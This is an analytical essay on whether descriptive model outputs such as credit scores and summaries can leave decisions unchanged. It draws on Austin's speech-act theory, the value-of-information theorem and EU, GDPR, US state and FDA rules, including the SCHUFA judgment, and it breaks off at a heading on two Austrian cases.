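# Can a descriptive model output be decision-neutral once people act on it?

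## What would it mean for a description to be decision-neutral?

A descriptive output is a statistic, summary, score or forecast that states how things are or will be and recommends no action. Statistical models and AI systems produce many such outputs, including credit scores, estimates of a patient's risk of infection, summaries of a job applicant's career and forecasts of river levels. People see these outputs when they make decisions. An output is decision-neutral if it leaves a decision as it would have been without it. Several laws on automated decision-making exempt tools that only describe, and the exemption is easiest to defend if descriptions leave decisions unchanged. Whether they do is partly an empirical question about loan officers, judges and doctors. It also depends on what "neutral" means, and the word has at least five easily confused meanings here.

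### One loan and one score

A woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank buys her file from a credit reference agency, which collects records of people's borrowing and sells access to lenders. A line in the file about two missed card payments is a description of her past. The agency's model also condenses the file into a score. Suppose the bank can translate that score into a 30% chance that she will default. That is a prediction. The CFPB's *What is a credit score?*, a page from the US consumer finance regulator, defines credit scores as predictions of credit behaviour that companies use to make decisions. If the bank's software then displays "refuse", that is a recommendation. The decision comes when the bank turns her down. Both the line about missed payments and the 30% are descriptive outputs, since neither is a recommendation.

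The agencies are careful to describe applicants rather than decide on their applications. According to Experian's *How credit reference agencies, lenders and other companies work together*, Experian does not approve or refuse applications, and does not learn which ones succeeded. In a joint notice, TransUnion's *Credit Reference Agency Information Notice (CRAIN)* (2024), the three main British agencies acknowledge that they produce scores and may help lenders build the models that assess applications, but say "we are not the decision maker".

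*On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, by Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, argues that a prediction has no direct impact on anyone and affects people only through a decision rule, such as "refuse above 20%", which the decision-maker sets. The same score can be used with a generous rule or a harsh one, so the paper concludes that only the use of a prediction model, not the model as such, can be the reason for unfairness.

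Scantamburlo and colleagues are right that the bank makes the decision. But the bank's rule takes the score as its input, and the score affects what happens to the applicant through that rule. The agency therefore can't conclude from their argument that its score leaves the bank's decision unaffected. They also concede that the two roles are hard to separate in credit scoring, because agencies may build banks' preferences into their models.

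### Five meanings of "neutral"

An output can be neutral in the sense that it recommends nothing. The 30% score is neutral in this sense because the decision to lend also depends on how much the bank recovers after a default. At that score, a bank that recovers most of its money might lend, while one that recovers none would refuse.

A description can be decision-neutral in the strict sense that it changes no choice, but this depends on whose choice is in question. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, dealt with a complaint from a Mrs B, whom lenders had turned down despite her high Experian score. The service explained that lenders don't use the score she could see, but run the underlying information from her report through their own systems. So the score was neutral for the lenders' decisions, though it may well have influenced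 hers if a high number encouraged her to apply.

A third possibility is that the output leaves the reported fact unchanged. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed. When asked for the last time whether he is sure it is dry, he says he lit it a little while ago to make sure. Credit files have a milder version of this problem. When an organisation searches a person's file, the agency records the search, so the next lender sees a changed file. TransUnion and its competitors warn that some organisations draw adverse inferences from some of these records, such as several searches by debt collectors.

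An output could also be called neutral if producing it required no value judgements. Even a credit score probably doesn't meet this standard, because someone has to decide how late a payment must be before it counts as a default.

Finally, an output may be neutral in the sense that nobody chose its content to push the decision in a particular direction. Suppose a broker wants a client's loan approved and sends the bank five true facts while holding back a sixth. The message contains no falsehoods or advice, but the broker chose every item to move the bank toward approval. Every description leaves something out, so selection alone does not violate this requirement. An agency that reports missed payments and omits shoe size also selects with lending in mind, but it includes facts because they bear on the decision.

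In practice, an output can have some of these properties without the others. A bank with a firm policy of lending to all existing customers may see "refuse" on the screen and lend anyway, so the software's recommendation has no effect. An accurate score that is sincerely produced and contains no advice can still alter thousands of loans.

### What the agency does in issuing a score, and what it brings about

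The philosopher J. L. Austin supplied the vocabulary for this last case in *How To Do Things with Words*. He separated three acts a speaker performs with a sentence. The locutionary act is saying certain words with a certain meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them, such as informing, warning, ordering or promising, and it rests on convention. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker may do by saying them, such as persuading, alarming or deterring somebody. In Austin's example, a man says "Shoot her!", in saying it urges or orders another to shoot, and by saying it gets him to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012), these distinctions now have something like canonical status in the study of language.

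When the agency issues the 30% score, it gives an estimate and may also cause a refusal. (The model does neither. The speaker, if there is one, is the agency that sells the score or the bank that shows it to an employee.) Establishing each act takes different evidence. Austin observed that we can establish whether someone was arguing without asking whether he convinced anyone. Similarly, an inspector could establish that the agency recommended nothing by looking at what it sent and under what understanding, but would have to go to the bank to learn whether the score changed the decision.

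Austin saw that information alone can influence what people do. One person may deter another from an action by telling him, "perhaps guilelessly yet opportunely", what its consequences would be. In a footnote he remarked that straightforward information almost always affects action, and that this is not surprising. He added that such effects do not stop a statement from being true or false. So a score's influence is not evidence that the score is inaccurate or that the agency has a hidden motive.

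J. L. Austin sorted utterances by their force, and two of his classes are especially relevant here. Verdictives deliver a finding, as when someone estimates, rates, ranks, describes or diagnoses. Exercitives decide or urge that something be done, as when someone orders, grants, advises or recommends. He compared the difference to that between a verdict and a sentence, or between assessing damages and awarding them. A credit score looks like a clear verdictive.

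Austin readily admitted that the border between these categories is less tidy than the labels suggest. When an umpire gives a batsman out, the finding may be mistaken, but the batsman is still out. Similarly, if a bank binds itself to refuse everyone who scores above 20%, the score remains an estimate that may be wrong about the applicant, but it settles the loan. Austin also listed warning among the exercitives. A figure of 30% in red type at the top of a loan officer's screen is close to a warning, although the same figure in a spreadsheet column is plainly just an estimate. So even the modest claim that an output recommends nothing depends on the setting as well as the wording.

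### What a score is worth to a lender

Austin's distinction shows that a score can change decisions without recommending anything. A short calculation supports the stronger conclusion that a score which changes no decision is worthless to a lender who cares only about profit on the loans it is considering.

Suppose a loan earns the bank 100 if the borrower repays and loses it 400 if the borrower defaults. At a default risk of *p*, the expected profit is 100(1 − *p*) − 400*p*, or 100 − 500*p*, so lending is profitable when *p* is below 20%. That threshold depends only on the bank's gains and losses. Suppose 10% of applicants default.

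| What the bank knows | What it does | Expected profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Only the average risk of 10% | Lends to everyone | 50 |
| A score that puts 80% of applicants at 5% risk and 20% at 30% | Lends to the 80%, refuses the 20% | 60 |
| A score that puts 80% of applicants at 8% risk and 20% at 18% | Lends to everyone | 50 |
| Exactly who will default | Lends to the 90% who will repay | 90 |

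The gain from 50 to 60 comes entirely from refusals. Out of 100 applicants, the bank lends to the 80 at 5% risk with or without the score, but uses the score to turn away the 20 at 30% risk. Six of those 20 would have defaulted, so refusing them saves the bank 2,400. The other 14 would have repaid, so refusing them gives up 1,400. The net gain is 1,000, or 10 per applicant.

Even if the score that sorts people into 8% and 18% is perfectly accurate, the bank's expected profit stays at 50, because both figures are below 20% and so the bank lends to both groups.

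This is an instance of the value of information theorem. Philosophers usually credit it to I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967, but Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces it to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in notes from the 1920s. Suppose someone can get a piece of information for free before deciding, will update on it correctly, and will then pick the act with the highest expected utility. In expectation, she does at least as well deciding with the information as without it. She does strictly better if there is some chance that, given the information, a different act would have higher expected utility than the one she would otherwise have chosen.

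For the proof, let *g*(*k*, *j*) be the utility of act *j* when the information turns out to be *k*, weighted by the probability of *k*. Without the information, the decision-maker must pick one act for all cases, and gets max<sub>*j*</sub> Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *g*(*k*, *j*). With it, she can pick the best act for each case, and gets Σ<sub>*k*</sub> max<sub>*j*</sub> *g*(*k*, *j*), which cannot be smaller. For the bank, lending contributes 60 from the safer group and −10 from the riskier one, while refusing contributes 0 from each. The bank therefore gets 50 from its best single policy, which is lending to everyone, and 60 from lending only to the safer group. As Skyrms points out, the gain disappears if every result would lead to the same act, or if the decision-maker already knows the result.

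Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false. On their view, the sound advice behind "look before you leap" is to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and gathering information first is rational only when it is a way of doing that. Reliance is this dependence of a choice on an output, so on their account consulting an output is worthwhile only as a way of relying on it.

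Weather forecasters reached a similar view by a more practical route. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) quotes the forecasting researcher Allan Murphy, who held that forecasts have no intrinsic value and gain value by influencing users' decisions. Murphy distinguished a forecast's quality, meaning how well it matches what happened, from its value, meaning the benefit it brings to someone making a decision. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide for specialists, still sets out this distinction. The CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value. The 8% and 18% score likewise has high quality but little value to the lender.

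A company that sells a score by promising better lending decisions therefore cannot also claim that the score doesn't change those decisions, though it can still truthfully say that it recommends nothing.

### Where the argument stops

A score that is worthless for one decision may be useful for another. A second bank that loses 500 on a default instead of 400 would have a threshold of about 16.7%. With the 8% and 18% score, it would refuse the 18% group, and its expected profit would rise from 40 to 41.6 per applicant. The first bank may also find the score useful if it decides more than whether to lend. The CFPB notes that companies also use credit scores to set interest rates and credit limits, and a borrower at 18% might pay more than one at 8%. An agency that shows its score is neutral for approvals therefore hasn't shown that it is neutral for pricing. *Adding Decision Problem Makes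 Information More Valuable* (2026) gives a formal treatment in which adding a separate decision to an existing one makes information more valuable to the person who faces both.

Some uses of information that seem to involve no decision in fact involve decisions by other people or at other times. In lending, the most important of these uses is accountability. Citizens Advice's *How lenders decide whether to give you credit* explains that a British lender that refuses someone after checking a credit file must give the reason and name the credit reference agency. People also have the right to see their data and have mistakes corrected. None of this has to change the loan in question, but the applicant still decides whether to complain. Another use is later learning. A bank that stores today's scores can compare them with next year's defaults to find out whether the model is any good, and then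 decide whether to keep it. Both uses widen the range of decisions that an output might affect, without undermining the argument.

Curiosity is a more genuine exception. Pettigrew presents a second version of the theorem, due to Graham Oddie, in which information improves the expected accuracy of a person's beliefs. The 8% and 18% score does improve accuracy. If a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.0900 for a bank that assigns everybody 10%, and 0.0884 for a bank with the score. Someone who simply wants to know therefore gains something from the score, even though no loan changes.

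A useful score also leaves many individual decisions unchanged, 80 out of every 100 in the example. The theorem is about the policy of consulting the score, assessed before anyone knows the result for a given applicant. A bank can therefore show, case by case, that the score made no difference to most of its customers without showing that its use of the score is neutral.

The theorem also assumes a decision-maker who handles information perfectly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of an AI output as how much it could reduce expected loss if its user made the best possible use of it. This value is never negative, because the user can always ignore the output. The paper adds that actual people misinterpret AI recommendations or give them too much or too little weight. Suppose a nervous loan officer at the first bank refuses the applicants at 18%. The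 score should not have changed any decisions, but it has now changed a fifth of them. Each refused loan had an expected profit of 10, so the average falls from 50 to 48. Evidence that a score is useless to a rational lender is therefore not evidence that it is decision-neutral when an actual lender uses it.

A number can also cause harm when people read it correctly. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) studies people who receive AI advice and then choose how much more information to gather, which takes effort, before they act. An officer who sees a reassuring 5% might not phone the applicant's employer, and would then decide with less information. The paper proves that, under some conditions, an AI signal with only two possible values changes people's investigation in a way that strictly lowers the expected quality of their final decisions, not counting any effort saved.

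### Why withholding the score is not neutral either

Whether a score changes a decision depends on the baseline, the situation with which the score's influence is compared. Treating it as neutral to withhold the score assumes that the baseline is having no score, but other baselines are also legitimate and can give the opposite answer. Suppose a score puts a loan applicant's risk at 5%. Compared with having no score, it made no difference to her, because the bank would have lent to her anyway. Compared with a score of 30%, it got her the loan, because the bank would have turned her down at that level of risk.

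The score's value also depends on what the bank already knows. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures a signal's value as the improvement in expected payoff from adding it to a stated set of existing information, which may be empty. The agency's score adds nothing to the bank's profits if the bank's records already separate the 5% applicants from the 30% ones, but it is worth 10 per applicant to a bank without such records.

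Withholding the score also affects applicants, and the effect depends on the mix of risks. In the example so far, a bank without the score lends to everybody, including 20 applicants in every 100 whom it would refuse if it had the score. If the proportions are reversed, so that 20% of applicants are at 5% risk and 80% are at 30%, the average risk is 25% and an average loan loses 25, so a bank without the score refuses everyone. With the score, it lends to the safer 20% and earns an average of 15 on each loan. In this pool, withholding the score denies loans to 20 applicants in every 100.

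Something like this happened in the United States in 2017, when non-bankruptcy public records were removed from consumer credit reports. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* finds that, among people who lost such a record, the likelihood of having a credit card rose by 1.2 percentage points after a year and that of having a car loan by 0.5 points. Their card limits and card debt both rose by 6%. Among people who had never had a record, credit shifted from parts of the market where records were common to parts where they were rare. Presumably lenders who could no longer see which individuals had a record relied more on how common records were among similar borrowers. The economist Seth Zimmerman, who has studied the deletion of credit information, warns in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that restrictions on information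 often hurt the people they are meant to help. The American case is more mixed, since people whose records vanished did get more credit, but deletion also moved loans from some people to others.

*Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) observes that nobody chooses in a vacuum, since features of the setting influence decisions even when nobody notices them. Cass Sunstein argues in the essay summarised in The Living Library's *Nudging and Choice Architecture* that such influence is unavoidable, and that even the weather nudges people. Decision-neutrality is still a meaningful idea even if every possible arrangement influences somebody. Once we specify the decision, the decision-maker and the baseline, we can say definitely whether a description is neutral, and the 8% and 18% score is neutral for a rational bank that only approves or refuses. The choice of baseline is harder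 to settle by calculation. An applicant at 30% risk would want her treatment compared with a world in which the bank had no score, while an applicant at 5% in the reversed pool would want that same world treated as the interference.

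## Which outputs does the law exempt as descriptive?

Several laws on automated decisions exempt tools that only calculate, summarise or present information. These exemptions don't cover every descriptive output. They usually cover a chart of regional sales and often cover a plain summary of someone's career, but they rarely cover an estimate of how likely a particular person is to default on a loan merely because it comes without a recommendation.

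These exemptions rest on four kinds of test, and most laws combine them. A form test depends on the output itself and the software behind it, for instance whether the output is an average or a score. A purpose test depends on what the supplier designed and sold the tool to do. A use test depends on what people do with the output, and an effect test on whether the output changes their decision. A supplier can apply the form and purpose tests before selling the tool, but the use and effect tests need evidence from the customer.

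### The sales dashboard

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems, so software outside its definition of an AI system is exempt from those rules. Under the Act, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" that can influence its surroundings. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) set out what this definition excludes.

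The definition excludes basic data processing, meaning software that follows fixed human instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. The Commission's examples include a database search for customers who bought a certain product last month and a program that calculates a population average from a survey. The definition also excludes software meant solely for descriptive analysis, hypothesis testing or visualisation. The main example is a dashboard that shows total sales, average sales per region and trends over time. The Commission adds that the dashboard does not recommend how to improve sales or which products to promote.

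The dashboard is exempt mainly because of how its software works, which is by adding, averaging and drawing charts. The lack of advice can't be the whole reason, as that remark suggests it is, because the Act lists predictions alongside recommendations. A machine-learning model that forecasts next month's sales and recommends nothing is still an AI system. Lack of influence can't be the reason either, since a manager may well close a shop after looking at the dashboard.

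The European Commission also excludes some predictions if a basic statistical rule could do equally well. Examples are forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, or always predicting that a share will trade at its historical average price.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, criticised the guidelines when they first appeared. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) focuses on exclusions other than the dashboard. The Commission lists logistic regression among methods that don't go beyond basic data processing, and treats many years of established use as a sign that a system belongs in this group. ICCL considers the age of a method irrelevant and finds the appeal to performance just as strange. It also cites a recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, which says that learning, reasoning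 or modelling takes a system beyond basic data processing. ICCL reads this to mean that any one of the three is enough.

This dispute matters for credit because lenders have for decades estimated the risk of default with logistic regression, which converts facts about a borrower into a probability. If the method were outside the definition, a bank's figure of 30% would not be the output of an AI system, and the Act's rules on credit scoring would not apply to it. ICCL reads the disputed paragraph as covering only regression that helps to speed up mathematical optimisation, so a regression used in decisions about people would still be an AI system. This seems the better reading, because the paragraph's heading is about optimisation and because it would be odd for the Act to name credit scoring as a high-risk use and then exclude a standard way of producing credit scores. However, only the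 EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

### Article 6(3) of the AI Act

An AI system faces much heavier duties if its intended purpose is among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III to the Act. These include recruitment, credit scoring, and decisions on public benefits and asylum. Article 6(3) lets a supplier take a system out of the high-risk class if the supplier intends it to do one of the following:

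- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- improve the result of something a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished text;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files.

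These tests concern the system's purpose, but the article also requires that the system not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Under the strict reading in a recital, the system must have no impact on the substance of the decision, and thereby on its outcome. A system that profiles people is never exempt. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as health, finances or performance at work.

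The European Commission has so far interpreted the article only in draft. Its guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, but the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May. In *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), the law firm Freshfields expected more consultation before adoption, and no final version seems to have appeared by late November.

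The duties have also been delayed. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU gave final approval in June 2026 to a law amending the Act. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

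In the draft, the European Commission reads the four conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Software that files visa documents under fixed headings such as "travel itinerary" performs a narrow procedural task. It no longer qualifies if it marks documents as more or less useful, hides some of them or suggests how credible they are. A tool that shows a benefits official the relevant legal provisions can be preparatory, because the information is general, but not if it evaluates the applicant's case.

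Under the draft, suppliers also can't avoid the high-risk class simply by requiring a human to approve each decision, or by splitting a system into modules that look harmless separately. If the modules' joint output materially influences a decision, the European Commission treats them as one system. In the draft's general principles, the Commission explains that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them. Suppliers assess their own systems, but they have to document the assessment and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can penalise those who misclassify a system to avoid the rules.

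One of the draft's examples is hard to reconcile with the strict definition of material influence. Software transcribes a conversation between a caseworker and someone applying for benefits, then writes a summary that the caseworker will use to decide eligibility. The European Commission would exempt this software if the caseworker is present and can check the summary, so that it is "only a supporting but not decisive element". But an output can affect the substance of a decision without being decisive. Suppose the applicant mentions that she cares for a disabled brother, but the summary leaves this out and the caseworker has forgotten it by the time he decides. The software has then changed the outcome. Being able to check the summary makes this less likely, but it doesn't mean that the software has no impact on substance.

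The profiling rule is less open to argument. According to the draft, sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, but drawing conclusions or making predictions about them is. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions. The tool could satisfy the condition on detecting patterns, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A default probability for a named borrower predicts something about her finances from her personal data, so it is profiling whether or not it comes with a recommendation to refuse the loan.

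### Statistics that nobody uses against an individual

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has an older, partial exemption for statistics. The GDPR still applies to the personal data that go into a statistic, but an organisation may, with safeguards, produce statistics from data it collected for another purpose. Recital 162 describes which results qualify. They must be aggregate data (a form test), and nobody may use them, or the personal data behind them, to support decisions about a particular person (a use test).

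The use test covers cases that the form test would miss. A bank may calculate that 10% of borrowers in a certain postcode default, which is an aggregate figure that identifies nobody. If the bank then refuses a woman a loan because she lives there, it is using the figure to support a decision about her and can no longer describe its purpose as statistical.

### Two American states

California and Colorado both have new rules for automated decision-making technology that start on 1 January 2027. Whether a technology meets California's threshold depends almost entirely on how a business uses its output. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the technology must "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review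 it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

The Californian rules apply when people rubber-stamp a model's output, but not when the output influences someone who is paying attention. If a loan officer understands a score of 30%, reads the rest of the file and is free to lend anyway, her bank is outside the rules even if the score persuades her to refuse.

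The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) starts with a much wider definition of the technology, which includes anything that processes personal data and computes an output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The duties apply when the output materially influences a consequential decision in a field such as lending, employment or housing. To count as a material influence, the output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor in the decision. The state's attorney general may clarify the definition of material influence by rule.

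The legislature then narrowed the law by excluding calculators, databases and any spreadsheet that needs a human to analyse it and contains no machine learning or language models. These exclusions depend on what kind of tool it is, and they apply however much the result matters to anyone.

Another exclusion covers a tool that an individual uses "solely" to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for "human review of administrative processing". It isn't clear whether a recruiter reading about an applicant is reviewing administrative processing. Summaries also appear in a separate list of things that are not consequential decisions, but that exclusion holds only if the system does not produce a score, prediction, classification or other inference that materially influences the result. A company whose summaries sway decisions would presumably prefer to rely on the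 "solely" exclusion, which has no condition about influence on the result.

The law separately excludes chatbots that give consumers information or recommendations if they meet two conditions. Nobody may market, configure or intend the chatbot for use in a consequential decision, and an acceptable-use policy must prohibit people from using its content in one. Such a policy is easy to write, so most of the protection has to come from the first condition.

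### Medical software that may recommend

American medical device law, by contrast, exempts even some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. Under the exemption, which Congress passed in 2016, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she isn't meant to rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

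The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets this exemption in its guidance on clinical decision support software. Under the 2022 version, a list of treatment options for a doctor to consider could qualify but a risk score for a specific disease could not, so the FDA could regulate a description but exempt a recommendation. The FDA relaxed its approach in January 2026 and now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

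If the concern is that doctors will rely on software uncritically, the absence of a recommendation is weak evidence that the software is safe. A doctor who sees only "risk of infection: 30%" has less to disagree with than one who sees a recommendation along with the guideline and test results behind it, even though the risk score doesn't tell her what to do.

### Three outputs under the same rules

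The table applies the non-medical rules to a regional sales chart, a chatbot's summary of a job application, and a default probability for one loan applicant.

| Rule | Main tests | Sales chart | Application summary | Default probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU definition of an AI system | Form | Outside | Inside | Inside, though logistic regression is disputed |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Purpose, effect, profiling | Not needed | Exempt if it only restates facts | Never exempt |
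| GDPR, recital 162 | Form, use | Statistical | Not statistical | Not statistical |
| Colorado | Form, purpose, use, effect | Outside | Probably outside if it only summarises | Covered if it affects the outcome |
| California | Use | Outside | Outside if the recruiter is properly involved | Outside if the loan officer is properly involved |

Suppose one region in the sales chart has a single salesperson. The region's total is then her personal sales record, and her manager might dismiss her because of it. The chart remains outside the AI Act because the software still only adds up sales. In Colorado, the legislature's exclusion still applies if the manager made the chart in an ordinary spreadsheet. Under the GDPR, though, the total is now personal data and supports a decision about a particular person, so it no longer qualifies as a statistical result.

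The job application is harder because the same chatbot can produce different kinds of summary. A recruiter might paste in an application and get back a list of jobs and dates. The European Commission accepts that software that displays an unaltered employment history may fall outside the high-risk category, and that converting degrees into standard categories may be preparatory. But if the chatbot describes the applicant as "a capable administrator with little leadership experience", it has evaluated her. The draft covers any assessment of merit or potential that appreciably influences the process, even if the recruiter makes the final choice.

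The supplier of a general chatbot may not know about this use. If it has clearly and consistently excluded recruitment in its documents and marketing, the chatbot isn't high-risk as sold. But according to the European Commission, a company that changes the intended purpose of such a system so that it becomes high-risk may take on the supplier's duties. In Colorado, the recruiter's plan to use the chatbot for hiring may also rule out the chatbot exclusion, because the condition on intent applies to any "person", not only the supplier. She would then have to argue that she used it solely to summarise. In California, the employer can safely claim human involvement if she understands the summary's limits, reads the application as well and has the authority to decide. If she reads only the summary, that claim is weaker.

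The laws disagree most sharply about the default probability. In the earlier loan example, the scores of 8% and 18% gave the bank no reason to refuse anyone. If the bank lends to everyone, the score affects no outcome, so it doesn't materially influence any decision under the Colorado law. If a nervous officer starts refusing people at 18%, the score does materially influence decisions, even though the supplier has changed nothing. In the EU, an AI system intended to produce this score for decisions on ordinary consumer loans is high-risk in both situations.

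The European Commission's draft also addresses the credit agencies' claim that they are not the decision-makers. It explicitly includes an agency that produces scores and passes them to a third party, which then decides on a loan. This is consistent with the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment on credit scores under the GDPR. But the draft's credit-scoring category excludes a separate system that only sets interest rates, even if that system relies on somebody's credit score. Colorado's law does cover prices and other terms if they are reasonably likely to limit a person's access to the loan.

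### Why have exemptions at all?

The most obvious reason to exempt some descriptive outputs is the work of compliance. A supplier of a high-risk system in the EU has to show that it performs accurately and that people can oversee it, and some of its customers have duties too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a draft template for the fundamental rights assessment that certain organisations must complete before they use an Annex III system. That effort may be worthwhile for software that ranks asylum seekers, but it is harder to justify for software that detects duplicate forms. The European Commission defends the limited list of high-risk uses as avoiding unnecessary burdens on most AI systems in the areas concerned.

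The Colorado General Assembly gave the state's law department $46,190 to implement the new act in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming the department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. With those resources, the department could not investigate every spreadsheet that helped someone make a decision.

Ordinary statistics also need protection, and an effect test is particularly bad at providing it. Governments collect unemployment figures and census data to help them make decisions. Given the value of information theorem, an exemption limited to statistics that never change a decision would protect only useless ones. The GDPR instead limits what people may do to individuals with a statistical result, so a ministry can still build a school because of a census.

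A supplier in the EU has to classify its system before putting it on the market. At that point, the supplier can examine the software and state its purpose, but it can't yet observe how much a loan officer at another company will rely on the output. Tests based on form and purpose can therefore be applied in time, though they sometimes exempt an output that later has a large effect on decisions.

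They also give suppliers a reason to redesign the output. A company that wants to avoid the rules on scores could replace "30%" with a sentence about missed payments and frequent changes of job. A loan officer might draw much the same conclusion from either. Colorado's reference to any "other inference" and the Commission's warning about "evaluative weight" give regulators a way to respond. To apply either phrase, though, a regulator has to look beyond the wording and judge how much the sentence implies about the borrower, and in Colorado also whether it affected the officer's decision.

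## When does the law treat a score as a decision?

Credit agencies say that they supply information and that lenders make the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be a decision if lenders rely on the score heavily enough. Colorado's new law uses a related test of whether an output materially influenced someone's decision. Under both rules the same score can be regulated or unregulated depending on how people use it, so someone has to establish how much it influenced their decisions.

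### The SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, legislation authorises it, or they have explicitly consented.

*OQ v Land Hessen*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2023, began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but it cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that it only sent information to its contractual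 partners, who made the decisions.

Nathan Genicot's commentary on the case, *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), gives her score as 85.96%. If that was her estimated chance of repaying, her estimated risk of default was about 14%, and the bank in the earlier example would have accepted her because it lends to anyone below 20%. Whether 85.96% is a bad score depends on the lender's cut-off, which SCHUFA doesn't set.

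Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score is already an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

Article 22 requires a decision, a word the GDPR doesn't define. The Court of Justice read it broadly, because the article covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects, and concluded that it could include calculating someone's probability of repaying. The decision also had to rest solely on automated processing, and everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. Finally, the decision had to affect the applicant significantly. The Court of Justice relied here on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to a refusal "in almost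 all cases". The Court of Justice held that where a score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, establishing the score is itself a decision.

This reasoning makes it much less useful for a bank to have an employee sign each refusal. The signature might show that the bank's own decision wasn't solely automated, but if the agency's calculation is itself a decision, that decision was made before the employee opened the file.

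The ruling depends mostly on the finding about refusals, which the Court of Justice did not examine. The Wiesbaden court had already assumed in its question that lenders draw strongly on the score. A high refusal rate among people with low scores would not be enough to prove that the scores caused the refusals, because a low score and a refusal could both reflect the same missed payments, which the bank might have noticed without SCHUFA. The Wiesbaden court evidently believed that the scores did cause them, and it may well have been right.

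### The gap in protection

The court also saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 if the score were treated as merely preparatory and only the lender's act counted as a decision. Someone subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If SCHUFA had made no decision, OQ could not have demanded this information from SCHUFA. The lender might have owed her an explanation, but it generally would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

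Once a score counts as a decision, it is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. German law had rules for credit scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that they counted as authorisation, because they regulated how a score is used and not how it is produced. German legislators had in effect accepted SCHUFA's description, in which the agency calculates the score and somebody else acts on it.

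Under this solution, as Genicot points out, whether the agency has made a decision oddly depends on how the bank uses the score. Suppose one bank refuses everyone below a certain score, while another reads the same score alongside bank statements and an interview. The agency has then made a decision about the first bank's applicant but perhaps not about the second's, although it did exactly the same thing for both. The agency also has to give some of the required information before it processes the data, when it may not know which bank, landlord, employer or insurer will buy the score.

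Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. He compares this with the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, under which agencies must disclose people's scores and the key factors that lowered them, whatever the scores are later used for. Treating every score as a decision would be simpler to apply, and a duty to explain a score seems reasonable even if the score influences nobody. A general prohibition with three exceptions is harder to justify for a score that a lender buys but ignores. The duty to explain could apply to all scores and the prohibition only to influential ones, though this would need new legislation.

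An agency could also try to control its legal position by contract, for instance by forbidding customers to refuse anyone on the score alone. Such a clause would help only if customers obeyed it. In SCHUFA's case, the Court of Justice looked at what banks did with the scores, and SCHUFA's own description of its role did not protect it.

### Two Austrian cases

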